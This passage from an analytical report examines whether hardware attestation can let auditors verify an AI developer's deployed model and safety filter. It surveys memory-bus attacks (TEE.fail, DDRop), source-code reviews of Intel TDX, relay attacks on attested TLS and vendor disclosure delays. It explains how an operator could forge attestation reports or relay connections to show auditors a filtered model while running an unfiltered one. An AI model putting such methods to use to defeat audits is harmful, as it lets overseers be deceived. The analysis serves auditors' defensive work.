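The WireTap paper describes the two attacks as complementary, because WireTap mainly breaks confidentiality and Battering RAM mainly breaks integrity. The difference matters less to an auditor than it might seem, because the data WireTap leaks include the attestation key.

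Intel said both attacks were specific to its third-generation Xeon processors with DDR4 memory. For a few weeks, a verifier could have responded by accepting reports only from newer machines.

### TEE.fail and fully updated machines

That option lost most of its value on 28 October 2025, when the WireTap researchers and their colleagues published TEE.fail, an attack that extends the same idea to DDR5 and affects Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. Intel lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as affected. Chuang and colleagues tested the attack on fifth-generation Xeon and AMD Zen 5 systems.

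The equipment again cost under $1,000, much of it second-hand, and the team argues that a computer hobbyist could afford and assemble it. The attack is passive. It also requires control of the kernel, the core of the host's operating system, which the researchers modified to steer what the protected software did and when. Schneier (2025) reports in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attack takes three minutes.

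The most serious result concerns Intel. Attestation for both SGX and TDX depends on one Intel-signed enclave that certifies each machine's attestation keys. The researchers extracted that enclave's secret key and used it to certify their own attestation keys. They could then sign a report about any software, on any computer, without running a TEE.

The machine whose key was extracted was fully patched, and Intel's system gave it the best possible status, "UpToDate". This undermines the last check that might have helped the auditor in the earlier example, which is the version numbers in the report. After some of the software attacks on AMD, a verifier could use version numbers to reject machines that lacked the fix. But a report forged with TEE.fail can carry the version numbers of a fully patched machine, because the key came from one. TCB recovery can't restore trust either, because there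 is no patch, and Intel has indicated that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors.

If Intel learned that someone had stolen a particular key, verifiers could stop accepting it. But Intel probably wouldn't find out, because the theft happens in the attacker's own building and the forged reports carry valid signatures.

The result for AMD was less severe. TEE.fail attacked Zen 5 processors with ciphertext hiding turned on, a feature that restricts the hypervisor but not a device attached to the memory connection. The attack extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, running inside a confidential virtual machine. An operator could use it to steal a virtual machine's secrets, perhaps including the key behind an auditor's encrypted connection. But TEE.fail did not report extracting AMD's own attestation key, so it is not evidence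 that an operator could sign AMD reports at will.

### Why NVIDIA's attestation failed as well

TEE.fail also defeated NVIDIA's GPU attestation without extracting a key from an NVIDIA chip. It exploited the way GPU attestation depends on the CPU's attestation.

A system with a GPU produces two reports, one from the CPU and one from the GPU. The GPU's report doesn't establish which computer is using the GPU, or for what, so the verifier relies on the confidential virtual machine for that information. Software inside the virtual machine requests the GPU's report, checks it and sends work only to a GPU that passes. The CPU's report is the evidence that the virtual machine is running the right software.

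Once the researchers could forge the CPU's report, they no longer needed to run unmodified software in the virtual machine. They presented an authentic GPU report from a different computer as their own. Two applications, a notebook tool for programmers and a front end for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation this way while running without any TEE protection.

The attack forges the CPU's report, which is more informative for AI oversight than the GPU's because only the CPU's report can identify the model and the safety filter. An operator who can forge it could show the auditor a genuine GPU in confidential mode while running a different model, without the filter, on other GPUs. Better protection inside the GPU would not prevent this, because the false evidence comes from the CPU.

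An auditor therefore can't assess the security of an NVIDIA system from NVIDIA's documents alone. The same GPU deserves less trust when paired with a processor whose attestation keys an attacker can copy. The choice of processor matters because the researchers, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), say they obtained attestation keys only "in some cases", and the published cases are Intel's.

### DDRop

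TEE.fail could read DDR5 memory but not change it. Researchers at KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google removed that limit in September 2026 with DDRop, an interposer that drops writes to memory. The old contents remain, and the processor later reads them as current. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares encrypted memory without freshness to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates. If somebody stops a new line from being written, the old line still makes sense to the reader.

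DDRop affects Intel's TDX and Scalable SGX (the server version of SGX) and AMD's SEV-SNP on machines with DDR5. The parts for one interposer cost $159 if the buyer orders enough for ten. That figure excludes research and assembly, but the design is public, so a later attacker would not have to repeat the research. The interposer runs at the memory's full speed, while earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice.

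The attacker needs one brief visit to install the interposer and must also control the host's BIOS and its operating system or hypervisor. The rest of the attack happens in software and does not require a bug in the targeted virtual machine.

The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that this was the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. Intel's trusted firmware keeps encrypted records of which memory belongs to which virtual machine. By making some of the firmware's writes disappear, the researchers gave a virtual machine of their own access to any part of the server's memory. They then obtained three results:

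- They read the private memory of another virtual machine.
- They switched another virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory in unencrypted form and put everything back. Each attempt had an even chance of success, as in the debug-mode attacks on AMD, and the victim's attestation status did not change.
- They replaced the measurement of their own virtual machine with that of a legitimate one. Intel's firmware then produced a valid report for software that was not running.

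The first two results hold only in TDX's default mode, which Intel calls logical integrity. An optional mode, cryptographic integrity, uses the 28-bit authentication code described earlier. In that mode the processor would detect tampering with another virtual machine's memory, because each machine has its own key and the codes would no longer match.

The optional mode does not prevent the third result, in which the attacker alters the records of a virtual machine that they launched themselves. Those records use that machine's own key, so the altered records carry valid codes.

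Cryptographic integrity protects a cloud customer from the host and from other customers, which is what most buyers want. But an AI company under audit is in the position of the attacker in the third case. It launches the virtual machine, chooses the software inside it and wants the report to describe different software. Insisting on the stronger mode would protect users' conversations better, but the auditor could still be deceived by a forged measurement.

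De Meulemeester and colleagues say that DDRop can also interfere with protected virtual machines on AMD, but they describe forged attestation reports only for TDX. Several of the software attacks had already broken AMD's attestation, and so had Battering RAM on DDR4 servers.

| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail | DDRop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | September 2025 | October 2025 | October 2025 | September 2026 |
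| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 | DDR5 |
| Products affected | SGX, SEV-SNP | SGX | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP; NVIDIA GPU attestation indirectly | TDX, Scalable SGX, SEV-SNP |
| Reported cost | About $50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 | Under $200 |
| Effect on memory | Read and changed | Read only | Read only | Changed; also read on TDX |
| Other control needed | Access of a rogue provider or insider | How the enclave runs | Operating system kernel | Operating system or hypervisor, and BIOS |
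| Effect on attestation | Undermined on AMD | SGX key stolen | Intel key stolen from a fully updated machine | TDX measurement forged |

### Guarded buildings

The usual reply to these attacks is that servers are kept in guarded data centres. Chuang and colleagues accept that vendors designed server TEEs for such places and left physical security to the operator. This argument is good when, for example, a hospital rents a virtual machine from a large cloud company. An attacker would have to find the right server among many thousands, open it and control its software. The company can divide the access needed for these steps among different employees.

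Even for the hospital, the argument is incomplete, because there are ways around the guards. De Meulemeester and colleagues list dishonest technicians or contractors, tampering with equipment before it arrives, and authorities compelling the company to give them access. KU Leuven also mentions large-scale government surveillance of the kind Edward Snowden revealed. All of these still require someone to get past the operator's security or overrule it.

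That security does not protect an auditor when the operator is the suspected attacker. An AI developer that owns its data centre also controls the operating system, the hypervisor and the BIOS, so it meets every other condition in the table.

The fall in price from $170,000 to $159 therefore matters less for this case than for others. It makes an attack affordable for a dishonest technician or a small hosting company, but a company that builds AI data centres could easily have paid the higher price. The risk of getting caught might still deter such a company, and that risk grows with the number of servers it has to alter and the number of employees who have to keep quiet.

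The operator's risk of being caught depends on the attack. To forge a measurement with DDRop, the operator needs an interposer in the server that produces the report, at least during the attack. An inspector who arrived without warning and opened the server might find it. A stolen key is harder to detect because the operator could extract it once and then remove the device, leaving no trace in the server. The operator might even have taken the key before the server entered the data centre. One stolen key could sign reports for many machines, but an auditor with an inventory of the chips could notice that those reports all appeared to come from the same processor.

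Chuang and colleagues suggest that verifiers accept reports only from machines in locations known to be secure, or only from specific processors on an approved list. Some services that depend on TEEs are already introducing such checks. These checks would stop a stranger from joining a service with a key extracted at home. They work less well against an operator that handled the processors before they were added to the list, because the operator may already have extracted their keys.

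The checks also require someone to establish that the server's location is secure. A cloud customer can leave this to the cloud company, since it already relies on that company's physical security. An auditor who leaves it to the AI developer has to take the developer's word, which attestation was supposed to make unnecessary. Evidence that the building is secure therefore has to come from someone the developer does not control. Redesigned memory encryption could reduce the need for this evidence, but only on processors that do not yet exist.

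## Source-code reviews and formal analysis of attestation protocols

Source-code reviews cover more of a TEE than an attack paper, which shows that one way in works but not how carefully anyone has checked the rest. Google has reviewed Intel's TDX twice and Microsoft has reviewed it once, each time with help from Intel's engineers. The later reviews focused on the TDX module, Intel software that runs in a protected mode of the processor and manages confidential virtual machines. Other researchers have used formal analysis, a mathematical check of a protocol's design, to study the connection between a verifier and the machine that sent the attestation report.

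### Three reviews of Intel TDX

Google's first review, published in 2023, examined the source code of version 1.0 before its release. The reviewers confirmed 10 vulnerabilities, all of which Intel fixed before releasing the final products, according to Google Project Zero, the company's vulnerability research team.

TDX 1.5 added live migration, which lets a host move a running virtual machine to another server, and partitioning, which divides one confidential virtual machine into several. *Technical Report of Joint Security Review by Microsoft and Intel* (Hania, Villard and colleagues, 2024) describes a four-month review of this version, which ended with two weeks on site. The team examined 29 possible lines of attack and confirmed six vulnerabilities. An attacker could use three of them to break TDX's core guarantee that virtual machines stay confidential and intact, either by forging attestation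 data or by taking over the whole TDX module.

The forgery exploited live migration. When a virtual machine moves, its measurement has to move with it, and a helper virtual machine protects the measurement on the way. But a verifier decides whether to trust the helper using attestation data that the helper itself was protecting. Hania and colleagues call this a circular trust relationship. A malicious host could exploit it to give its own virtual machine the measurement of a legitimate one and get a validly signed report. The machine could even appear as non-migratable in the forged report, so rejecting all migratable machines would not have protected a verifier. Intel's fix keeps the host from changing the record of the helper during a move. The flaw was rated medium severity, at only 6.0 out of 10.

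Google reviewed Intel TDX again in 2025, spending five months on version 1.5. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) reports five vulnerabilities. The most serious, with a severity score of 7.9, let a host switch a virtual machine into debug mode during migration, after the machine had passed attestation, and then read everything in it. The attack needed only one server, which could act as both source and destination. The other four vulnerabilities leaked memory belonging to the TDX module and scored between 4.1 and 4.4. *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* (Valamehr, 2026), Intel's account of the project, reports another 35 weaknesses, bugs and suggested improvements.

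| | Google, 2023 | Microsoft, 2024 | Google, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 1.0, before release | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Access | Source code and Intel's engineers | Source code, design documents and Intel's engineers | The same, and a server that could run TDX |
| Special tools | — | Cornelius, an emulator that runs Intel's code without TDX hardware | A toolkit for live tests; Gemini and NotebookLM |
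| Vulnerabilities | 10 | 6, scored 6.0 to 7.9 | 5, scored 4.1 to 7.9 |
| Lesser findings | 5 areas to strengthen | 15 recommendations | 35 weaknesses, bugs and suggestions |

Microsoft has published Cornelius, so an auditor's own experts could use it to test Intel's code.

Both reviews of TDX 1.5 left out MCHECK, the Intel firmware that verifies a server's security configuration. Hania and colleagues say that the security of everything they reviewed relies on MCHECK. Google's team could not get the firmware's source code and describes it as undocumented, closed and complex. Both teams also excluded the SGX side of attestation, which signs TDX reports. The TEE.fail researchers extracted a key from that side.

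### How new features enlarge the trusted computing base

Live migration, partitioning and the other changes in version 1.5 added 34,862 lines of code to the TDX module. About 8,000 of these only define data fields, processor settings and tables for migration, but the rest is code that has to work correctly. All the added code belongs to the trusted computing base of every TDX virtual machine.

The problem is larger than the number of lines suggests because new code also interacts with old code. Live migration gave the module a second way to create a virtual machine, and the debug-mode flaw arose because the module did not properly separate the two procedures. Microsoft's team had reported missing checks in the part of the module that receives migrated machines, where Google's team later found its most serious flaw.

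Flaws in a feature can harm even customers who never use it. Swidowski and colleagues add that Intel sometimes ships a feature in the module before the other software it needs is ready, which exposes customers to the risk before anyone can use the feature. They recommend settings that switch a feature off for a whole server and appear in the attestation report. They also recommend rewriting the module, which is currently in C, in a language such as Rust that prevents many of the memory errors C allows.

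Google says that it has never enabled live migration for TDX on its production servers, so the debug-mode flaw did not expose its customers. An auditor can't assume that an AI developer is as cautious, but can reject any attestation report that shows a virtual machine as migratable. This check is useful only on servers with Intel's fix for the earlier forgery.

### What the AI tools contributed

Google's second review also tested AI as a code reviewer. The team gave Gemini 97 of the module's functions, one at a time, with the relevant parts of the specification, and asked it to find places where speculative execution could leak memory, the type of weakness behind Foreshadow. The analysis took about three minutes per function, roughly five hours in total.

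Gemini produced about 200 reports. Almost half were duplicates, and others were based on a wrong threat model, for example flagging memory that the host could read anyway. People spent about three days reducing the list to 16 distinct cases. Intel had already fixed nine of these, and two would not work on real hardware. The remaining five were new and led to three of the review's five official vulnerabilities, all with a score of 4.1.

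Gemini was less useful for finding other programming errors. Its reports usually looked plausible, so they took a long time to check, and it sometimes overlooked a safety check on the line just before the supposed error. Because Gemini rarely reversed a conclusion within a conversation, the team used a fresh session to assess each report before a person did. They used NotebookLM, another Google AI tool, only to look things up in Intel's manuals. Frama-C, a conventional code analyser, flagged several possible memory errors, all of which were false alarms.

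The exercise was limited partly by its model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could not take in the whole module and its specification at once. Newer models are far more capable, so a repeat would probably find more flaws with less human checking. Attackers can run the same exercise because Intel publishes the module's source code.

### Flaws found and flaws remaining

Reviewers can report what they examined and found sound, which attack papers seldom do. Google's team considered whether a host could learn secrets by repeatedly exporting the same memory during migration and comparing the encrypted copies. The migration code prevents this with a counter that changes the encryption each time, a protection that server memory encryption lacks. The team estimated that a host would need about 2,285 years to exhaust the counter and make the encryption repeat.

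Reviewers also notice weaknesses that don't require an attack. If an operator updates the microcode of a running server, new attestation reports do not reflect the change until Intel's signing enclave restarts. Nothing then prompts the virtual machine to request a new report. An auditor would therefore have to ask for reports at launch and regularly afterwards.

The totals of 10, 6 and 5 vulnerabilities might suggest that TDX is running out of flaws, but they are not comparable. The teams examined different code, with different tools and for different lengths of time. Statisticians do have a way to estimate how many flaws remain, borrowed from the counting of wild animals. If one team finds n₁ flaws, a second team working independently on the same code finds n₂, and m of them are the same, then the total is roughly

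N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose two teams review the same code and find 10 and 6 flaws, with 3 in common. Multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap gives an estimated total of 20 flaws. The teams have found 13 of these, leaving an estimated 7. The TDX reviews don't provide a usable overlap, because Intel fixed known flaws and changed the code between reviews. The formula also assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. The flaws both teams miss tend to be harder to find, so the estimate is usually too low.

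A stronger test would give two teams the same version at the same time and keep their results separate until both finish. An overseer could ask Intel or AMD to arrange this. At least one team should have no commercial interest in the product. Google and Microsoft both have one, because they rent out confidential virtual machines.

### Tying a report to a connection

Formal analysis can reveal flaws in a protocol's design, which remain even when programmers implement it perfectly. A researcher writes down the protocol's messages, its security goals and the attacker's powers, and a program such as ProVerif searches for any sequence of messages that defeats a goal. The program treats the encryption as unbreakable, so the flaws it finds are in the protocol.

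Muhammad Usama Sardar, a researcher at TU Dresden, has applied this method to attestation for several years. Sardar's *Formal Specification and Verification of Architecturally-defined Attestation Mechanisms* models TDX attestation together with the initialisation that comes before it. In this model, integrity, freshness and secrecy all failed if only the components in Intel's stated trusted computing base were trustworthy. Earlier models covered only the attestation protocol and did not reveal these failures.

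*Attested Secure Channel Establishment* (Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues, 2026) concerns attested TLS. TLS encrypts most web traffic, and a server normally proves its identity to the client with a certificate. The paper points out that this establishes trust only in a network name. Attested TLS adds an attestation report, so that the client also learns what software is at the other end.

The auditor in the earlier example used a simple form of this. The virtual machine put a hash R into its report, where

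R = H( public key ‖ random number )

The auditor then used the public key to open an encrypted connection. The designers of such schemes have long known that the report and the connection might belong to different machines. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018), which describes Intel's early RA-TLS design, warns of "relay attacks", in which a compromised machine presents another machine's properties as its own.

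*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) identifies a related problem in RA-TLS and a proposed internet standard. Both replace the server's usual certificate with attestation evidence. The client can verify that it has reached a genuine TEE running the right software, but not whose TEE it is, so an attacker can divert the connection to a different server. An auditor trying to check a machine in a declared data centre could receive a valid report from a machine somewhere else.

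### Seven methods that fail

Keeping the usual certificate can prevent diversion, but relay attacks remain possible. Sardar, with Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet, analysed seven ways to bind a report to a connection while the connection is being set up, a stage that engineers call the handshake. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, list them. Four put a single value into the report:

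- a random number that the client sends as part of TLS
- a separate random number that the client chooses for attestation
- a value that TLS derives early in the handshake
- the server's public key

The other three combine these values. None of the seven prevented a relay attack, in which the client accepts a report from one machine while connected to another.

The auditor's formula is one of the seven. It shows that a genuine TEE created a key, but R contains nothing specific to the auditor's connection. An attacker who obtains the matching private key can substitute any machine for the TEE, and the report will still pass every check. Sardar (2026) says in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* that all the methods fail once this key leaks.

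A secure method would tie the report to a secret that only the two ends of this connection share. Sardar distinguishes three levels of protection. The first ties the report to the first secret the two sides agree on, the second to the key for the rest of the handshake, and the third to the key that encrypts the data. Each level implies the ones before it. According to his March 2026 disclosure, none of the methods reached even the first level.

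To carry out a relay attack, the attacker has to extract the private key from the TEE. NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists physical access, speculative execution and side channels as possible ways to do it. The TEE.fail team extracted signing keys from software inside an AMD virtual machine. An operator who could do the same could not sign false AMD reports, but a relay attack wouldn't require false reports. The auditor would receive a true report about the approved filter while talking to a machine with no filter.

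### Affected systems and their makers' replies

The official vulnerability record, CVE-2026-33697, has a severity score of 7.5 and covers only versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI. The researchers say the same weakness affects other systems, including Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp.

| System | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Accepted the finding in February and later redesigned its protocol |
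| Contrast (Edgeless Systems) | Published a security advisory in July; still vulnerable, according to Sardar and colleagues |
| Private Processing (Meta) | Updated its specification; still vulnerable, according to Sardar and colleagues |
| Prototype of the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group | Archived in July |
| Privasys | Archived its early attestation code in September and moved to attestation after the handshake |

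The security company Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system in 2025 without finding the relay attack. Sardar reports that its reviewers did not use formal methods.

Cocos AI's developers accepted the analysis but defended their existing protection. In *TLS and TEEs*, Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina argue that the protocol is secure as long as the private key never leaves the TEE, and that an attacker must both break the TEE's isolation and intercept the connection. This defence is reasonable for a customer who trusts the cloud company's physical security. But an AI developer under audit runs both the server and its network, so it could easily intercept the connection and would have only the TEE's isolation left to break.

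Oina and Miladinovic, in *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, later announced a redesign that reaches the second of Sardar's levels. Cocos AI still published two critical advisories in August 2026, each scored 9.1. One concerned a verifier that could accept an AMD report with an empty hash field. Formal analysis of a protocol does not catch a mistake like this unless the model includes the verifier's actual code.

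Sardar and colleagues compare the severity score of 7.5 for CVE-2026-33697, a relay attack on Cocos AI, with 5.9 for Fabricked and 4.0 for Staleus, and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest parts of confidential computing. The scores are poor evidence for this, because the relay attack works only after another attack has extracted a key, while Fabricked lets a host forge attestation reports directly. TEE.fail has no score at all because the vendors consider physical attacks out of scope. Their list of 14 published entries also counts the original Cocos AI flaw three times, since three organisations recorded it separately.

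Press coverage went further than the research. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) summarises a report in The Register whose headline, as quoted by the confidential computing vendor Anjuna, suggested that a fix may not exist. Anjuna's reply, *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, argues that the researchers broke a particular way of building the protocol, not the hardware or attestation itself. Anjuna has a commercial interest in this distinction, but the formal results support it. Better protocols are possible, but they would still depend on hardware that other researchers have broken.

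### The search for a standard

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols, has a working group called SEAT on combining attestation with TLS. SC Media reports that the group is building formal verification into its work. In July 2026, the proposers of one of the vulnerable designs withdrew it. A successor proposal adds a second attestation after the handshake. Sardar and colleagues argue that the second attestation may stop relay attacks, but that the first then adds complexity for no benefit.

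They want developers to attest only after the handshake, when both sides already share a secret that the report can include. A verifier needs this mechanism anyway, because it has to repeat attestation during a long connection. The disadvantage, which Cocos AI's developers mention, is that some data may flow before the client has checked the report. An auditor could avoid this by sending nothing sensitive until the check is complete.

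Sardar is also an author of a rival design, and the document urging developers to switch is an individual proposal that the IETF has not endorsed. But his evidence is easier to check than most because he and his colleagues have published their models for others to run. The scientific conference ESORICS 2026 accepted the paper on relay attacks.

Other researchers have proposed different remedies. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents TLSLatch, which ties attestation to the current connection without changing existing applications or certificates. Its developers tested it on a confidential virtual machine from the chip maker Hygon. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes proving that a machine belongs to a trustworthy organisation in whose buildings physical attacks are infeasible. This would keep a customer from being diverted to an attacker's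 server, but it would help an auditor much less, because the organisation that owns the machine is the one under suspicion.

Sardar and colleagues use AI agents as a motivating example and warn against treating attestation as proof that an agent is under control. An attestation report can describe the agent's software, but it does not establish what the agent has permission to do, who is responsible for its actions or whether anyone can still intervene.

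### Dependence on digital signatures

Even a flawless TEE with a secure connection depends on digital signatures, which are secure only while nobody can work out the private key from the public key. This condition is part of ProVerif's assumption that cryptography is unbreakable.

Someone who broke a chip maker's signature scheme could forge attestation reports and the chip maker's own certificates without opening a server or finding a flaw in its software. An inventory of approved chips would not help, because the forger could sign as any chip on the list. TCB recovery would not help either if the new keys used the same scheme. The chip maker would have to move its certificates and attestation keys to a different scheme, and every verifier would have to accept the change.

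Private keys also have to be unpredictable. Sardar and colleagues cite a flaw in some AMD Zen 5 processors, CVE-2025-62626, in which an instruction could return insufficiently random numbers while indicating success. They stress that the flaw does not show a weakness in the security processor's own random number generator. But software inside the virtual machine creates the key for a TLS connection and may rely on such instructions. The attestation report can include the public half of a weak key with no sign that the key is weak.

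A future break in a signature scheme could also weaken old evidence. An auditor might keep years of signed reports to show that an operator followed the rules, but after a break anyone could forge a report from an earlier year. A record of when each report arrived would preserve the reports' value as evidence. Google Cloud already stores copies of its customers' attestation reports in a log that nobody can alter, according to Swidowski and colleagues. If an AI developer runs its own servers, the auditor would have to keep the log.

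## How long flaws went undiscovered and how vendors responded

Old attestation reports also lose value when researchers find a flaw in the machines that signed them. Many of the flaws described in earlier sections were present from the day the product went on sale. An operator who found one before the researchers did could have forged reports for years, and TCB recovery would not expose the forgeries because it restores trust only from the patch onwards. An auditor therefore needs to know how long flaws tend to go undiscovered, and how quickly vendors and operators act once someone reports them.

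### Four intervals

The latent period runs from the first sale of an affected product to the first known discovery of the flaw. Researchers rarely publish the date they discovered a flaw, so the date they told the vendor usually has to be used instead. The embargo runs from the date they told the vendor to publication, and researchers keep the flaw secret until then so that the vendor can prepare a fix. The wait for a patch starts on the same date and ends when the vendor releases a fix. The wait for installation runs from that release until the operator has updated its servers.

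If L is the latent period, P the wait for a patch and I the wait for installation, a machine bought on the first day of sale is vulnerable for a total time of

T = L + P + I

The embargo is not in the sum because it overlaps with the other intervals. It still matters to an auditor, who does not know about the flaw until the embargo ends.

| Break | First sale of affected products | Report to vendor | Publication | First fix | Vendor's position |
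|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD microcode signatures | June 2017 | 25 September 2024 | 3 February 2025 | 13 December 2024 | Treated as in scope |
| Battering RAM | March 2021 | February 2025 | 30 September 2025 | None | Out of scope (Intel and AMD) |
| RMPocalypse | March 2021 | Unknown | October 2025 | Unknown | Treated as in scope |
| TEE.fail | January 2023 (Intel) | Unknown | 28 October 2025 | None | Out of scope (Intel and AMD) |
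| Fabricked | October 2024, or March 2021 if it affects older generations | 3 August 2025 | 14 April 2026 | 26 November 2025 | In scope |
| Staleus | November 2022 or earlier | September 2025 | By August 2026 | Unknown | In scope |
| DDRop | Unknown | Unknown | September 2026 | None known | Reply unknown; both threat models exclude it |
| Mior | October 2024 or earlier | Unknown | November 2026 | 12 August 2026, in part | Fixes under way |
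| Skyfall | Unknown | Unknown | November 2026 | 12 August 2026, in part | Fixes under way |

The dates of first sale are the launch dates of the oldest processors that the vendor lists or the researchers tested. The microcode flaw went undiscovered the longest. AMD lists the EPYC 7001 series among the affected products, so the flaw was more than seven years old when Google reported it. SEV-SNP did not exist for the first half of that time. The period is three and a half years if counted from March 2021, when the first processors that supported SEV-SNP launched.

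The list of affected products can also change after publication. AMD added Zen 5 to its microcode advisory on 7 April 2025, two months after the public announcement, and was still aiming to release the server fix later that month. An auditor relying on the February version could have wrongly concluded that Zen 5 machines were safe.

### Fabricked as an example

Schlüter and colleagues told AMD about Fabricked on 3 August 2025 and published it on 14 April 2026, 254 days later. AMD released its fixes in stages during the embargo.

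| Processor series | Fix released | Days after the report to AMD | Days before publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPYC 9005 (Zen 5) | 26 November 2025 | 115 | 139 |
| EPYC 7003 | 2 December 2025 | 121 | 133 |
| EPYC 8004 and 9004 | 15 December 2025 | 134 | 120 |
| Embedded 7003 | 2 January 2026 | 152 | 102 |
| Embedded 8004 and 9004 | 2 February 2026 | 183 | 71 |
| Embedded 9005 | Planned for April 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |

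Patches for most products therefore took between four and six months. The embedded Zen 5 chips, which are used in equipment such as network and storage devices, still had no fix when AMD published its advisory.

Operators usually could not install AMD's fixes on the day AMD released them. AMD tells customers to get the new BIOS from their server's manufacturer, which has to build and test it first. Public figures for this delay are scarce. MiTAC Computing's notice about the microcode flaw is dated 10 June 2025, nearly six months after AMD's first fixes. The firmware may have been available before the notice, so this gives only a rough idea of the delay.

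An auditor could directly measure how long operators took to install a fix. Every attestation report includes the platform's version numbers, so a log of reports shows when each server moved to the fixed version. A host that exploits Fabricked can misreport its software, but its old firmware cannot compute the key that belongs to a newer version.

The latent period is harder to establish. The researchers demonstrated Fabricked only on an EPYC 9135, which went on sale on 10 October 2024 according to *Staleus*. On that basis, the latent period was 297 days. But AMD also issued fixes for the EPYC 7003 series, launched in March 2021. If the attack works on those processors too, the latent period was 1,602 days.

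This uncertainty matters for old evidence. Suppose an auditor has kept reports that an EPYC 7003 server signed in 2022. An operator who knew about the flaw could have forged them if Fabricked affects every generation, but if it affects only Zen 5, it gives no reason to doubt them. The auditor has reason to doubt the reports in either case, because RMPocalypse is known to affect every generation that supports SEV-SNP.

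### Why the latent periods are probably too short

A table like this includes only the flaws that someone has found. Suppose a processor goes on sale with ten flaws and researchers find one at the end of each year. After three years, the known flaws have an average latent period of two years. The average for all ten is five and a half years, but nobody can calculate it until the last flaw is found. New products make the underestimate worse, because a processor that has been on sale for two years cannot yet have a known flaw with a latent period of three years.

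Someone may also have found a flaw before it was first made public. Intelligence agencies and criminals do not announce what they find, and neither would an operator who planned to deceive an auditor. Different people sometimes find the same weakness at about the same time. Intel attributes WireTap and Battering RAM, which appeared within days of each other, to "two sets of independent researchers". If two university teams could each find the weakness, a well-funded company could have found it earlier and kept quiet.

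How long a flaw stays hidden also depends on how many people look for it. One group at ETH Zurich found RMPocalypse, Fabricked, Staleus and Mior, which all involve the way AMD's security processor uses memory. Several of these flaws had existed for years, and the group reported Fabricked and Staleus to AMD about a month apart. A flaw may go undiscovered for years only because nobody has studied that part of the chip. Likewise, a product with no known flaws, such as a new processor with little public documentation, may have had few people examining it.

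The memory-bus attacks exploit a weakness that was a deliberate design choice and was never hidden, so the term "latent period" is misleading for them. The four years between the first affected servers and Battering RAM are the time researchers took to build a cheap device that exploited the weakness. An auditor should assume that these machines were vulnerable to a capable operator from the day the operator bought them.

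CVE numbers are an unreliable guide to dates. The year in a CVE number shows when somebody reserved it, which may be long before publication. The numbers also don't follow the order of discovery. AMD heard about Fabricked before Staleus, but Fabricked is CVE-2025-54510 and Staleus is CVE-2025-54509.

Reports that nobody has exploited a flaw are also weak evidence. The Hacker News found no sign that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory. But security companies look for attacks mostly by watching network traffic and examining victims' computers, and an operator that attacks its own server is unlikely to ask them to investigate.

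### What the embargo hides from an auditor

Embargoes give operators time to install a fix before attackers learn about the flaw. This works when the attacker is an outsider. In AI oversight, the operator may be the attacker, and the embargo can give it information that the auditor lacks.

According to Google's account, reproduced in Solar Designer (2025), *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*, AMD gave its customers a confidential fix for the microcode flaw on 17 December 2024, about seven weeks before the announcement. Google made a one-off exception to its usual disclosure policy to allow the delay, which came to 131 days in all. It then held back the technical details for another month so that users could re-establish trust in their machines. A large AI company that buys AMD servers could be among the customers who receive such a fix. It would then know that a flaw existed,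 and could study the fix to work out what the flaw was, while the auditor went on accepting reports from unpatched machines.

That embargo also failed early. On 21 January 2025, Tavis Ormandy, one of the Google researchers who had found the flaw, told a public mailing list that a computer maker seemed to have leaked the patch. Asus had mentioned it on a download page for one of its motherboards. TechTarget's *AMD, Google disclose Zen processor microcode vulnerability* reports that the page came down and AMD said it was aware of the problem. By then other people were discussing how to extract the patch. When someone asked Ormandy whether an attacker could get around the patch by going back to an older version, he did not know, because AMD had not let him see it until then.

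An embargo is less useful when no patch is coming. The Battering RAM team told Intel and AMD about the attack in February 2025 and published it on 30 September, at least 214 days later. Operators still had no patch to install when the attack was published. If they had been told about it earlier, they could have used those months to restrict access to their servers.

Auditors could ask vendors to include them in the group that receives confidential fixes. Vendors could tell them which version a verifier should require, and by what date, without explaining the flaw. This would add another party that might leak the information, but it would remove much of the operator's advantage.

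### Which attacks the vendors agreed to fix

AMD accepted Fabricked as a vulnerability within its threat model, assigned it a CVE number and issued fixes. It also acknowledged that Staleus was in scope. Both responses were to be expected, since AMD's published threat model treats the hypervisor and the BIOS as untrusted.

Intel likewise fixes flaws that software updates alone can correct. It announced firmware updates for the TDX module on 10 February (Intel, 2026) and 11 August (Intel, 2026), both times for flaws that it rated as high severity. On 11 August it also released microcode for a flaw in some Xeon 6 processors (Intel, 2026), which someone who controlled System Management Mode, the processor mode that firmware uses, might have exploited against TDX.

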